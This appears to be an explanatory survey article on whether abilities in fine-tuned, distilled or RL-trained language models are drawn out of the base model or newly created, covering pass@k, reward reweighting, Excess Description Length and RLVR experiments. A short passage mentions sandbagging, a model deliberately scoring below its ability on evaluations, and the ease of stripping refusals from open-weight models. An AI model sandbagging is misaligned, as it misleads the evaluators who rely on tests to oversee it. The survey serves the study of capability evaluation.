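# Capabilities that appear in fine-tuned or distilled AI models but not in their base models

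## Base models, derived models and what counts as a missing capability

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that its developer sets by training. Developers usually take an existing model, the base model, and change it into a derived model that suits their purpose better. Sometimes the derived model can do things that the base model failed to do in tests. Anyone who relied on those tests will then underestimate the derived model. It is often unclear whether the training added a new ability or the tests missed one that the base model already had.

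In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report an unusually clear case of a model gaining an ability through further training. Their puzzles come from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a text notation for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so that no model could have seen the solutions in its earlier training. In the family they call HAS, the factory must accept robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles, and it never produced a working factory. They then trained it on 742 other HAS puzzles, at first giving partial credit for each test case the factory passed, and later giving credit only for complete solutions. The resulting model solved the whole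 family. On a harder family, PREPEND, partial credit did not help and the model still produced no complete solutions, so further training does not always produce the desired ability.

### How developers make a derived model

A neural network's weights are numbers that each set how strongly one unit acts on another. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. Two copies with identical weights have identical abilities, so if a derived model passes a test that its base model failed, either the weights differ in a way that affects the result or someone ran the two tests differently.

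Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. The model learns to predict the next word over an enormous body of text, for weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more, and in doing so learns facts, grammar and a good deal of skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "base model" only for the product of this stage. The *Hub documentation* from Hugging Face, a large public site where developers share models, uses the term for whatever model somebody started from. The wider sense is more useful for asking what a particular round of training changed. Sun and colleagues, for example, used Qwen3-4B-Instruct as their base model, although its makers had already trained it to follow instructions.

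Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues a model's training on examples of the desired output, such as questions paired with good answers, and makes similar outputs more probable. This is imitation, but Li and Liu (2026) point out in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that imitation need not be weak. The examples may come from people, a search program or a stronger model, and may contain things the base model would rarely or never have produced.

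Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts at problems, without worked answers. An automatic check marks each attempt right or wrong, for example by comparing a maths answer with the key or running a program against its tests. Training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. If no attempt succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce, which is why Sun and colleagues had to begin with partial credit.

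Distillation trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher, which is usually larger and more capable. The student may learn from the teacher's finished texts or, if the developer has access to them, from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word.

Developers can do any of this training at low cost with low-rank adapters. They leave the base model's weights unchanged and train a small add-on, which represents the change to each large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1 per cent. In *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) class adapters as a partial and modular change, since a user can attach or remove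 them. They also rightly object that people use "fine-tuning" to mean updating all the weights, updating some layers or training only an adapter.

Some derived models are made without further training. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines merging as combining the weights of several networks into one model, in the simplest case by averaging them. Compression makes a model smaller and reduces the compute needed to run it, for instance by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantisation) or by deleting weights that seem to matter little (pruning). It is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, but changing the weights can alter it.

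### A student has two ancestors

A distilled model can gain abilities from its teacher as well as from its base model, so checking whether the base model had an ability covers only one of the two sources. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. This model started with the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and was then trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. If it solves a problem that Qwen2.5-Math-7B cannot, the ability may well have come from R1, in which case more testing of Qwen2.5-Math-7B would not have revealed it.

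The teacher is also easier to lose track of than the base model, because none of its weights end up in the student. Hugging Face lets publishers label a model's relationship to its base as a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantised version. A merge can list two or more bases, but none of the four labels describes a teacher.

The base model in a comparison can itself be a derived model. Yue and colleagues also test DeepCoder-14B, a programming model that its developers trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B using reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was distilled from R1, so any capability it gained from R1 counts as the base model's own.

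### Four reasons for a failed test

The base model may lack the ability. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example, Codex, which OpenAI made by training its GPT models on 159 gigabytes of Python code. Chen and colleagues tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with automatic tests. With one attempt per problem, the GPT model with 12 billion parameters solved none and the Codex model of the same size solved 28.8 per cent. Smaller GPT models stayed near zero even with 100 attempts. Surprisingly to the researchers, starting from GPT made training faster but gave no better final result than training from scratch. If GPT had a hidden ability to write Python, we would expect starting from it to help more. However, the paper also mentions that GPT-3 could write simple programs from a description,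 so a score of zero on HumanEval doesn't mean that the base model couldn't program at all.

A model may also have the ability but succeed only occasionally. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems that Codex solves in a single attempt with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. One attempt at the hardest problem will almost always fail, but 100 attempts have about a 39 per cent chance of producing at least one success. If further training raised the probability of success on that problem from 0.005 to 0.9, users would see what looked like a new skill, although training had only made an existing one appear more often.

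A base model may also seem to lack an ability because the prompt and the tools did not bring it out. A pretrained model continues text, and it may continue a question with something other than an answer. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples in the prompt, to treat them the same as the trained models, and often got unformatted or nonsensical replies. With enough attempts, the base models still produced correct, properly formatted solutions. Tools matter too, because a model that cannot run its own code may fail a task that it would finish if it could check its work. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) lists sensitivity to small changes of input, to context and to the strategy used at run time among the sources of uncertainty that most evaluations do not measure.

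The remaining possibility is that the developer trained the base model to refuse. This applies only where the base model has had safety training, which is common for the models that people build on. A refusal can hide an ability that the model still has. Bengio and colleagues note that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A derived model without these safeguards may answer questions that its base model refused, without having learned anything new.

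Testers can run more attempts to look for a rare success, try better prompts and tools to look for an ability that the first set-up left dormant, and use a harmless task that needs the same skill to check whether refusal was the obstacle. Lack of ability has no direct check. Testers can only infer it by ruling out the other explanations, and they may always have overlooked a prompt that would have worked. The Manufactoria result holds up fairly well by this standard. The puzzles are harmless, so refusal is an unlikely explanation. The prompt described the notation in full and gave an example, and 128 attempts per puzzle is generous.

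### Capability and propensity

Refusal is a propensity, something a model tends to do, rather than a capability, something it is able to do. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes propensities as systematic tendencies in behaviour, such as biases, stylistic preferences and personality-like traits. Its tests cover four: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and the habit of giving opinions on matters outside one's competence. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in these tendencies led to predictable differences in task performance.

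A test score reflects both what a model can do and what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes a related distinction between competence (having a capability) and performance (showing it successfully). The gap can be wide when a model sandbags, meaning that it does worse on an evaluation than it could. A low score may then reflect a tendency to underperform in tests, and later training that happens to remove this tendency would look like a large gain in ability.

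The distinction between capability and propensity also determines what evidence is needed. A single success shows that a model can do something under the conditions of the test, provided luck is not a plausible explanation. A propensity is a rate, so estimating it takes many ordinary interactions. If a model starts to flatter its users after fine-tuning, its base model could probably already write flattery on request, and fine-tuning changed how often the model does it unasked. That change can matter as much for safety as a new skill, but testing what the base model can do will not predict it.

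### Counting attempts with pass@k

Because success can be rare, researchers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. Yue and colleagues use large values of k because average scores can underestimate a model that fails a hard problem on the first few tries but would solve it with more.

The obvious way to measure pass@5 is to sample five answers and see whether any of them works, but the result then depends heavily on which five came up. Chen and colleagues instead sample a larger number of answers, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

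pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers that are all wrong. The fraction is the chance that a random selection of k answers contains no correct one, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that the selection contains at least one. The last step is to average this chance over all the problems in the test. Chen and colleagues used 200 samples per problem, for values of k up to 100.

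Suppose one of ten answers is correct and k is 5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five answers, and C(9, 5) = 126 of them leave out the correct one. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 126/252, or 0.5, although the single-attempt rate is only 0.1. Five answers are half of the ten, so the correct one is as likely to be chosen as not. Putting the observed rate into 1 − (1 − 0.1)^5 instead gives 0.41. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), which still treats the formula of Chen and colleagues as standard, warns that this shortcut gives results that are systematically too low.

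A model's score can depend heavily on k, the number of attempts allowed. Codex solved 28.8 per cent of HumanEval problems with one attempt and 70.2 per cent with 100. Scores also depend on other settings, such as temperature, which controls how varied the outputs are. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100. Raising k is useful only up to a point. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large number of attempts even random text would contain the solution, and in mathematics a model can reach the right number through wrong reasoning. Researchers therefore dispute what pass@k measures at high k.

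If none of the n answers is correct, the formula gives 0 for every k up to n, but the true success rate may still be above zero. By the usual 95 per cent standard, 128 failures on one puzzle are compatible with a success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent. The 12,800 failures across all 100 Manufactoria puzzles reduce the upper limit on the average rate to roughly one in 4,300, which still allows for a rate of one in a million.

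Whether a capability counts as missing also depends on the scoring rule. Partial credit gave the training a usable signal, so some of the base model's factories must have handled some test cases correctly, and the model scored zero only on complete solutions. Li and Liu make this point more generally. They define accessible support as the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within a finite budget, and treat it as relative to the model, the sampling method, the success criterion and the computation allowed. Calling a capability "absent" is therefore meaningful only if the test, the prompt and the number of attempts are specified. "Qwen3-4B cannot do Manufactoria" is too vague to be true or false. Another laboratory could check the claim that Qwen3-4B produced no complete solution to any of 100 HAS puzzles in 128 attempts each, with the notation explained in the prompt. That claim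 leaves open what a better prompt or a million attempts would have found.

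## Theory: is a capability uncovered by training or created by it?

Further training can make a success common if the base model solves a puzzle even once in a million attempts, but it has no successes to reinforce if the model never solves it. Some theorists therefore ask how probable a behaviour was before training. Others measure how much information the training had to supply.

Li and Liu use probabilities to distinguish elicitation from creation. Training elicits a behaviour when it makes the behaviour more reliable and the base model could already practically produce it. Training creates a capability when it extends what the model can practically produce. They argue that SFT, which imitates examples, and reinforcement learning, which involves trial and error, both mainly shift probability among outputs that were already within reach, as long as the trained model stays close to its base.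 They therefore reject linking SFT with elicitation and reinforcement learning with creation.

### Training as reweighting

Take a single prompt, and write p0(y) for the probability that the base model gives answer y and q(y) for the probability after training. In reinforcement learning each answer earns a reward, R(y). Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the base model, so that the pursuit of reward does not ruin the model's other abilities. Training then looks for the q that maximises

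average reward − β × KL(q ‖ p0)

The KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average of ln(q(y)/p0(y)) over the trained model's answers, and it is zero if training has changed nothing. β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

At the best q, no small transfer of probability from one answer to another can improve the total. For that to hold, R(y) − β ln(q(y)/p0(y)) must have the same value for every answer. Solving for q(y) gives

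q(y) = p0(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, training multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by a factor that depends only on the reward, and then rescales.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. The factor for correct answers is e^10, or about 22,000, and the factor for wrong ones is 1. If the base model is right with probability 0.001, the weights after multiplication are about 22.0 for correct answers and 1.0 for wrong ones, so the trained model is right about 96 per cent of the time. If the base model is right once in a billion attempts, the trained model is right only about 0.002 per cent of the time.

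The price of drift explains the difference. Moving all the probability onto correct answers costs β ln(1/p0), which comes to 0.69 for a starting probability of 0.001 and 2.07 for one in a billion. A reward of 1 covers the 0.69 but not the 2.07. A lower β makes the same move cheaper:

| Base model's chance of a correct answer | After training, β = 0.1 | After training, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | over 99.9% |
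| 1 in 100,000 | 18% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.002% | 33% |

The developer chooses β, so the formula contains no natural probability below which elicitation stops.

Li and Liu bring SFT under the same formula by finding the reward that would make the formula produce exactly the answers in the training examples. That reward is β ln(p_demo(y)/p0(y)), where p_demo(y) is how often answer y appears in those examples. It is positive for answers that are more common in the examples than in the base model's output. This is a way of describing SFT, and Li and Liu acknowledge that real SFT never computes such a reward. Any target distribution can be written in this form if the base model gives each answer in it a probability above zero, so the fact that SFT fits the formula is no evidence that SFT only elicits existing capabilities.

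For reinforcement learning, the formula describes the best possible outcome, which a real training run may never reach. If the model succeeds once in a billion attempts, a run that draws a million answers has about a 0.1 per cent chance of producing any success to reward. Removing the penalty would not help, because the model would still have to find a correct answer first.

The reweighting formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas in a neural network all prompts share the same weights, so training on one puzzle can change the answers to another. The Manufactoria model solved puzzles it had not trained on. People call the result a capability because of this carry-over, but the formula has no term for it. Li and Liu accept that the path an algorithm takes through the weights can strongly affect the outcome, but they treat that as a separate question from how the outputs change.

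### What the base model can practically reach

A language model gives nearly every string of text a probability above zero, including the right answer to a problem far beyond its ability. Whether an output is strictly impossible for the base model is therefore not a useful test of whether training created a capability. Li and Liu instead use accessible support, the behaviours a model can produce within a stated budget. They sort the possible effects of training into four regimes.

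In the mildest regime, the base model already behaves as wanted under ordinary sampling, the training examples cover that behaviour well, and training makes it more consistent. Much instruction following, formatting and style falls in this regime, where Li and Liu expect SFT and reward-based methods to produce similar results.

Other behaviours, like the 0.001 example above, lie in the base model's tail, where a single attempt almost always misses them but a large batch of samples contains a few. Scores can jump after training, so researchers can easily mistake the gain for a new capability. Reinforcement learning may well beat ordinary SFT here, because its automatic check picks out rare successes that the written examples do not contain. Li and Liu propose a fairer comparison, in which SFT trains on successful answers selected by the same kind of check. If this closes the gap, reinforcement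 learning's advantage came from the selection.

A behaviour is behind a barrier when it requires a series of unlikely steps. If a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right once in 100 tries, it produces a complete proof once in 10^20 attempts, which is too rare to ever be sampled. But if a checker can mark each step, and the system keeps each correct step before trying the next, about 1,000 tries are enough. Search, tools and rewards for intermediate progress can all change the problem in this way, as partial credit did for the HAS puzzles. Li and Liu count this as creation. They agree with those who say that reinforcement learning can create capabilities, but they credit the whole system that produces and preserves the intermediate steps.

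*Primitives and Paths* (2026) supports the idea of a barrier with experiments on synthetic tasks. It distinguishes between a model's ability to perform the elementary steps of a task and whether it ever completes the whole task. Rewarding final outcomes improved only models that already produced some complete solutions, so mastering the steps was not enough. After the researchers trained models to combine the steps, some complete solutions appeared, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains.

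In the last regime, the base model will not produce the behaviour under any realistic budget, and neither the training examples nor the model's own attempts contain it. This leaves SFT with nothing to copy and reinforcement learning with nothing to reward. Li and Liu add that new data, more pretraining or a different architecture can bring the behaviour within reach.

How this scheme classifies a capability depends on how many answers are sampled. Suppose a base model solves a type of puzzle once in 100,000 attempts. A tester who draws 12,800 answers has about a 12 per cent chance of seeing a success and will probably report that the ability is missing. A developer then trains the model by reinforcement learning and draws 1.6 million answers in the process, which should include about 16 successes for training to amplify. The training would count as creating the ability at the tester's sample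 size but as eliciting it at the developer's. The distinction between tail and barrier shifts in the same way, because a behaviour behind a barrier is also just a very rare behaviour until someone finds a way to check the steps.

Li and Liu concede the point. They call accessible support a diagnostic concept, say that it has no unique estimator, and report no experiments of their own. The concept is still useful, but whoever applies it has to justify their choice of budget. For safety testing, the sensible choice is the budget of the people who might train the model further. A test that draws far fewer answers than a training run can therefore miss abilities that the run would find.

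### Counting the information that training supplies

Rarity can also make a behaviour seem harder to train than it is. An answer that the base model gives once in a billion attempts is out of reach for training that only rewards the model's own answers. But someone who knows the answer can specify it with about 30 bits of information, since 2^30 is roughly a billion. One written example can carry that much, so bits are a better measure of difficulty for SFT than attempts.

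Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, do this with a quantity they call Excess Description Length, or EDL. It builds on a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the right answer. Measured in bits, the loss is −log2 of the probability that the model gave to that answer. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 50 per cent has a loss of 1 bit, one that gave it 25 per cent has a loss of 2 bits, and one that was certain of it has no loss. The definition is

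EDL = (ℓ1 + ℓ2 + … + ℓn) − n × L_test

where ℓi is the loss on training example i just before the model trains on it, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on fresh examples of the same kind.

For example, a model might have losses of 2.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 bits on four training examples, a total of 4.0 bits. This means it gave the right answer a probability of 25 per cent on the first example and about 76 per cent on the fourth. If the finished model has a loss of 0.4 bits on fresh examples, the EDL is 4.0 − 4 × 0.4 = 2.4 bits.

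Donoway and colleagues explain why this counts as information by imagining two people, Alice and Bob, with identical copies of the base model. Both have the questions in the training set, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them to Bob one at a time, using a code based on the model's current predictions, so the more surprising an answer is, the more bits it takes. After each answer, both train their copies identically. Bob ends up with the same finished model as Alice, and in the example above she has sent him 4.0 bits. With the finished model, the answers to four new questions would still take 1.6 bits. The difference, 2.4 bits, is what the model has absorbed and can use on new questions.

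EDL is practical because it can be calculated from the training log and an ordinary test set. Its value depends on the training procedure, so comparisons between models or tasks need to use the same one. A lower learning rate, for instance, keeps the model's loss high for longer, which changes the total. EDL is normally zero or more, but it can fall below zero if training goes on so long that the model gets worse on fresh examples.

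### What EDL counts and what it leaves out

Donoway and colleagues work through several simplified cases, which they offer as illustrations and not as accurate models of neural networks.

If someone picks the answers at random from four options, no model can do better than a loss of 2 bits per question. Encoding a hundred training examples takes 200 bits, and encoding a hundred fresh ones would take the same, so the EDL is zero. The model may have memorised every training answer, but that doesn't help with new questions. Random labels are therefore a good control. They also show a limit of the measure, because a model that has memorised a hundred random passwords can do something its base model could not, yet its EDL would be about zero.

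A single decisive example can have the opposite effect. Suppose eight rules for a task seem equally plausible, and for one particular question seven of them give "no" and one gives "yes". A model that weights the rules equally gives "yes" a probability of one in eight. If the right answer is "yes", the loss is 3 bits, only one rule survives, and the model can then answer every question correctly. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit on average, but this one carries 3 because it was unlikely. Donoway and colleagues use this case to illustrate elicitation. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might reply "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and one example is enough to show which kind of reply is wanted.

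Their formal proposition for this case is less general than it seems. It assumes that only one rule fits the observed answer and that the rules divide evenly among the possible answers. Both can be true only if there are as many possible answers as rules. The proposition therefore does not cover the yes-or-no case with eight rules, although the direct calculation above does.

EDL is an average over all inputs, so rare ones have little effect on it. A rule that saves 3 bits on 1 per cent of questions improves the average by only 0.03 bits per question. This is a serious drawback for someone worried about one dangerous skill, since a large change in that skill could have almost no effect on the EDL measured on a broad test set. Measuring EDL only on questions about that skill avoids the problem.

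Format can make EDL misleading in a different way. If the training answers all begin with "The answer is", the base model will assign those words a low probability at first and then quickly learn to predict them. EDL per example therefore starts high and drops, whether or not the model is learning anything about the task itself. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

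### How elicitation and teaching differ as data grows

The best clue to whether training elicited or taught a capability is how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. If the capability is latent, the earliest examples contribute most and each later one adds less, so EDL per example falls steadily. EDL per example may rise for a while if the capability is missing, because what the model has already learned helps it learn more from new examples.

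Donoway and colleagues model teaching as a collector's problem. A task consists of K separate concepts, each training example shows one of them at random, and the model handles a concept well only after seeing an example of it. If knowing a concept saves Δ bits each time it comes up, the expected EDL after n examples is approximately

KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)]

EDL per example rises until n is about 1.8 times K, then falls as most examples repeat what the model has already learned. The table below applies the formula to 100 concepts of 2 bits each. The last column shows the earlier eight-rule task, where the first example identifies the rule and the total stays at 3 bits.

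| Training examples | Teaching: total bits | Teaching: bits per example | Elicitation: bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| 179 | 107 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.003 |

An experimenter has to test a wide enough range of dataset sizes to see the rise. Someone who compared only 179 and 1,000 examples would see a fall in both cases. Format learning can also produce an early fall in a task that later turns out to need teaching. The shape also depends on each concept needing its own example, which may not be true of real skills.

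The method has a more basic limitation for predicting what a derived model will be able to do, because calculating EDL requires training the model on examples of the capability. The current theory also covers only SFT, and Donoway and colleagues leave reinforcement learning for later work.

### Experiments with EDL

Donoway and colleagues announce a companion paper with experiments and summarise its results. *Bits That Count* appears to be that paper, since it applies the same measure to the same question. The experiments used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

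As predicted, EDL per unit of text fell steadily as the training set grew for latent abilities, but rose at first for missing ones. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from a single example were in many cases enough to unlock much of a model's best performance, while teaching a missing ability took orders of magnitude more information to reach a comparable level. When the researchers shuffled the answers at random, EDL fell to nearly zero.

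In the most persuasive experiment, researchers taught models a skill such as multiplication, using operator notation, before training them on the target task. This cut the information needed for the target task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and changed the results from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern. Because only the earlier training changed, this is good evidence that EDL depends on prior knowledge and not just on task difficulty. It also suggests that "latent" covers both finished skills that only need the right prompt and skills that a base model may learn with very little further training because it has learned something closely related.

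Low-rank adapters performed worse than full fine-tuning once the training had to store more than a certain number of bits per trainable parameter. The threshold was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and above 1 bit for teaching. Donoway and colleagues say they have no theoretical explanation for these values. A storage limit cannot fully explain the difference, because an adapter of a given size can store the same amount in both cases. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize* (2026) trained adapters to memorise random sequences and measured 2.00 bits per parameter on Qwen2.5-1.5B, though the true capacity may be higher. If that figure is typical, the adapters in the elicitation experiments fell behind full fine-tuning long before they were full.

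*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reaches a similar conclusion by counting parameters. It reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands could close 95 per cent of it. A hundred 32-bit parameters hold at most 3,200 bits, which is very little room for a new skill, so where they closed half the gap, most of the ability must already have been in the base model. The 95 per cent figure is weaker evidence because 10,000 parameters could hold up to 320,000 bits. Some of the gap may also have come from answer format rather than ability.

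### Can a prompt replace fine-tuning?

If fine-tuning often supplies so little information, a tester might hope to supply it in the prompt instead of changing the weights. Language models can learn a task from examples in their prompt, which is called in-context learning. Sharma (2025), in *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques*, claims to prove formally that this can reproduce the results of SFT. According to the theorem, for any model made by SFT and any margin of error, some prompting method and some number of examples bring the base model's output probabilities within that margin of the fine-tuned model's. For typical tasks, the error should shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples.

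The theorem implies that every capability gained through SFT was already within the base model's reach, but only if the model has unlimited computation and an unlimited context, so that the prompt can be of any length. It also assumes that the tester has the fine-tuning data, which outsiders often lack.

The proof relies on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, being Turing-complete under idealised conditions, meaning that they can carry out any computation a computer can. Sharma argues that the base model can therefore simulate the derived model, whose behaviour is computable. This step is doubtful, because Turing completeness means only that for any computation there is some transformer with suitable weights. A particular base model, with weights fixed by its pretraining, may not carry out that computation when given a list of examples.

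The more detailed theorems in the same paper include an extra error term, η, for the imperfections of in-context learning. Sharma assumes that η is small, while noting that it depends on the model's capacity and the prompt. But η would be large if the base model lacked the capability. In that case, the theorems guarantee only that the error is at most a small number plus η, whose size is unknown.

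In Sharma's own example, the general result requires an impractically long prompt. Matching a derived model's next-word probabilities in 100 contexts, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or word pieces) and an error of 0.1, would take about 4.6 billion examples. The paper cites one million tokens as a large context. The theorem's examples are also samples of the derived model's own output, so anyone who could collect them would already have the derived model and could test it directly.

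The paper's figures for simple classification are much lower, at around 500 examples for the same error. It suggests that 30 well-chosen examples could nearly match fine-tuning on 50,000 for sorting customer-support messages, but it reports no experiment to confirm this and leaves tests on standard benchmarks to future work.

Prompting with examples is still an easy and useful test. If a base model performs a task after seeing a few dozen examples in its prompt, it can do the task without any change to its weights, and a developer could probably bring out the ability with little training. If the model fails, the tester learns much less, because fine-tuning can use far more examples than a prompt can hold and can adjust the weights to fit them.

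## Experiments with reinforcement learning: what it adds to the base model

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues published the experiment behind much of the current argument about RLVR. It compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions when both got many attempts at each problem. With enough attempts, the base model should catch up if RLVR only makes its existing solutions more frequent, but stay behind if RLVR lets the trained model solve problems the base model can't.

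Most of the models tested came from other groups. For mathematics, the base models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters). Most of the RL-trained versions came from SimpleRLZoo, a project that had trained such models on school and competition problems using GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem, reinforces those that score above the group's average and discourages the rest.

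The tests covered six sets of maths problems, three of programming problems and two of maths problems with pictures. The base models used for programming and pictures had already been trained to follow instructions. Both models in each pair got the same prompt and number of attempts, typically 128 per problem on the larger maths sets and 1,024 on the American competitions AMC 2023 and AIME 2024.

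### The base models catch up

The RLVR models did better than the base models with a single attempt at each problem. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then usually overtook them. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, one RLVR model was almost 30 per cent ahead with one attempt but fell behind as attempts increased. The base models also overtook the RLVR models on programming and picture problems.

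Yue and colleagues also ran their own training, which shows how the effect develops. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from a set called Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The pass@256 gap between the models is about seven problems after 150 steps, which is nearly a tie, and about 43 after 450 steps. Yue and colleagues also tried six reinforcement learning algorithms on another set, MATH500, and all six finished slightly ahead of the base model at 256 attempts. Their summary that base models do better at large k is therefore too strong for some of their own runs. On Omni-MATH, RLVR more than doubled the single-attempt score but did not increase the number of problems the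 model could solve in 256 attempts.

The lists of solved problems show a similar pattern. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and its RLVR version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the RLVR model solved 20, including one the base model missed.

Yue and colleagues then measured how predictable the RLVR model's solutions were to the base model. These solutions were about as predictable as the base model's own more typical ones, which suggests that RLVR mostly selects from what the base model would already write. The test covered only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model.

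### Distillation gives a different result

Yue and colleagues ran the same comparison on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k scores were well above its base model's at every k tested, while those of the RLVR version of the same base model were not. They conclude that distillation can give a model new ways of reasoning, whereas current RLVR relies on those the model already has.

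A straightforward explanation is that a teacher can supply solutions the student would never have found by itself. However, the comparison covers only one distilled model, and the two trained models learned from different data.

### Problems gained and problems lost

A model's average score can stay the same while the set of problems it solves changes, so Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models problem by problem in *The Invisible Leash*. They counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt passed an automatic check. They allowed far more attempts than Yue and colleagues did: 4,096 or 8,192 for most maths problems and between 1,024 and 16,384 for logic, science, programming and factual questions. The table gives the paper's totals for six RLVR models.

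| RLVR model | Solved before and after training | Solved only after | Solved only before | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

After RLVR, the models could still solve 93 to 99 per cent of the problems that their base models could. In every case, the problems they could no longer solve outnumbered those they could newly solve. Wu and colleagues call this an "invisible leash", meaning that training makes existing successes more reliable but seldom takes the model far beyond them.

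ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost 175 of the 2,563 problems its base model had solved (6.8 per cent) and gained 48 of the 841 the base model had missed (5.7 per cent). These rates are much closer than the raw counts because the base model had solved about three times as many problems as it had missed.

Chance also accounts for some of the changes. If a model solves a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average, a test with 8,192 attempts has only about a 63 per cent chance of recording a success. Two identical models would get different results on such a problem nearly half the time. But chance should produce gains as often as losses, so it poorly explains why losses outnumbered gains in all six comparisons.

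Single-attempt scores can be a misleading measure of which problems a model can solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL-1.5B-v1 succeeded on 96 per cent of first attempts and its base model on 12 per cent, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, the RLVR model scored 28 per cent with one attempt and the base model 4 per cent, but within 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40 per cent of the problems and the RLVR model 30 per cent.

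Wu and colleagues also compared imitation and reinforcement learning more fairly, by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same maths problems once with SFT and once with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. SFT kept or increased the number of problems solved within 256 attempts on all six tests, while DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, DAPO was ahead with one attempt (41 per cent to 36) and SFT was ahead with 256 (67 per cent to 55). The comparison still favoured SFT, because it learns from complete written solutions, while RLVR uses only the final answers.

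### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Most of the maths results depend on checking only the final answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64 per cent chance of including the correct one. Language models do not guess uniformly, but more attempts still give a base model more chances to reach the correct answer without valid reasoning.

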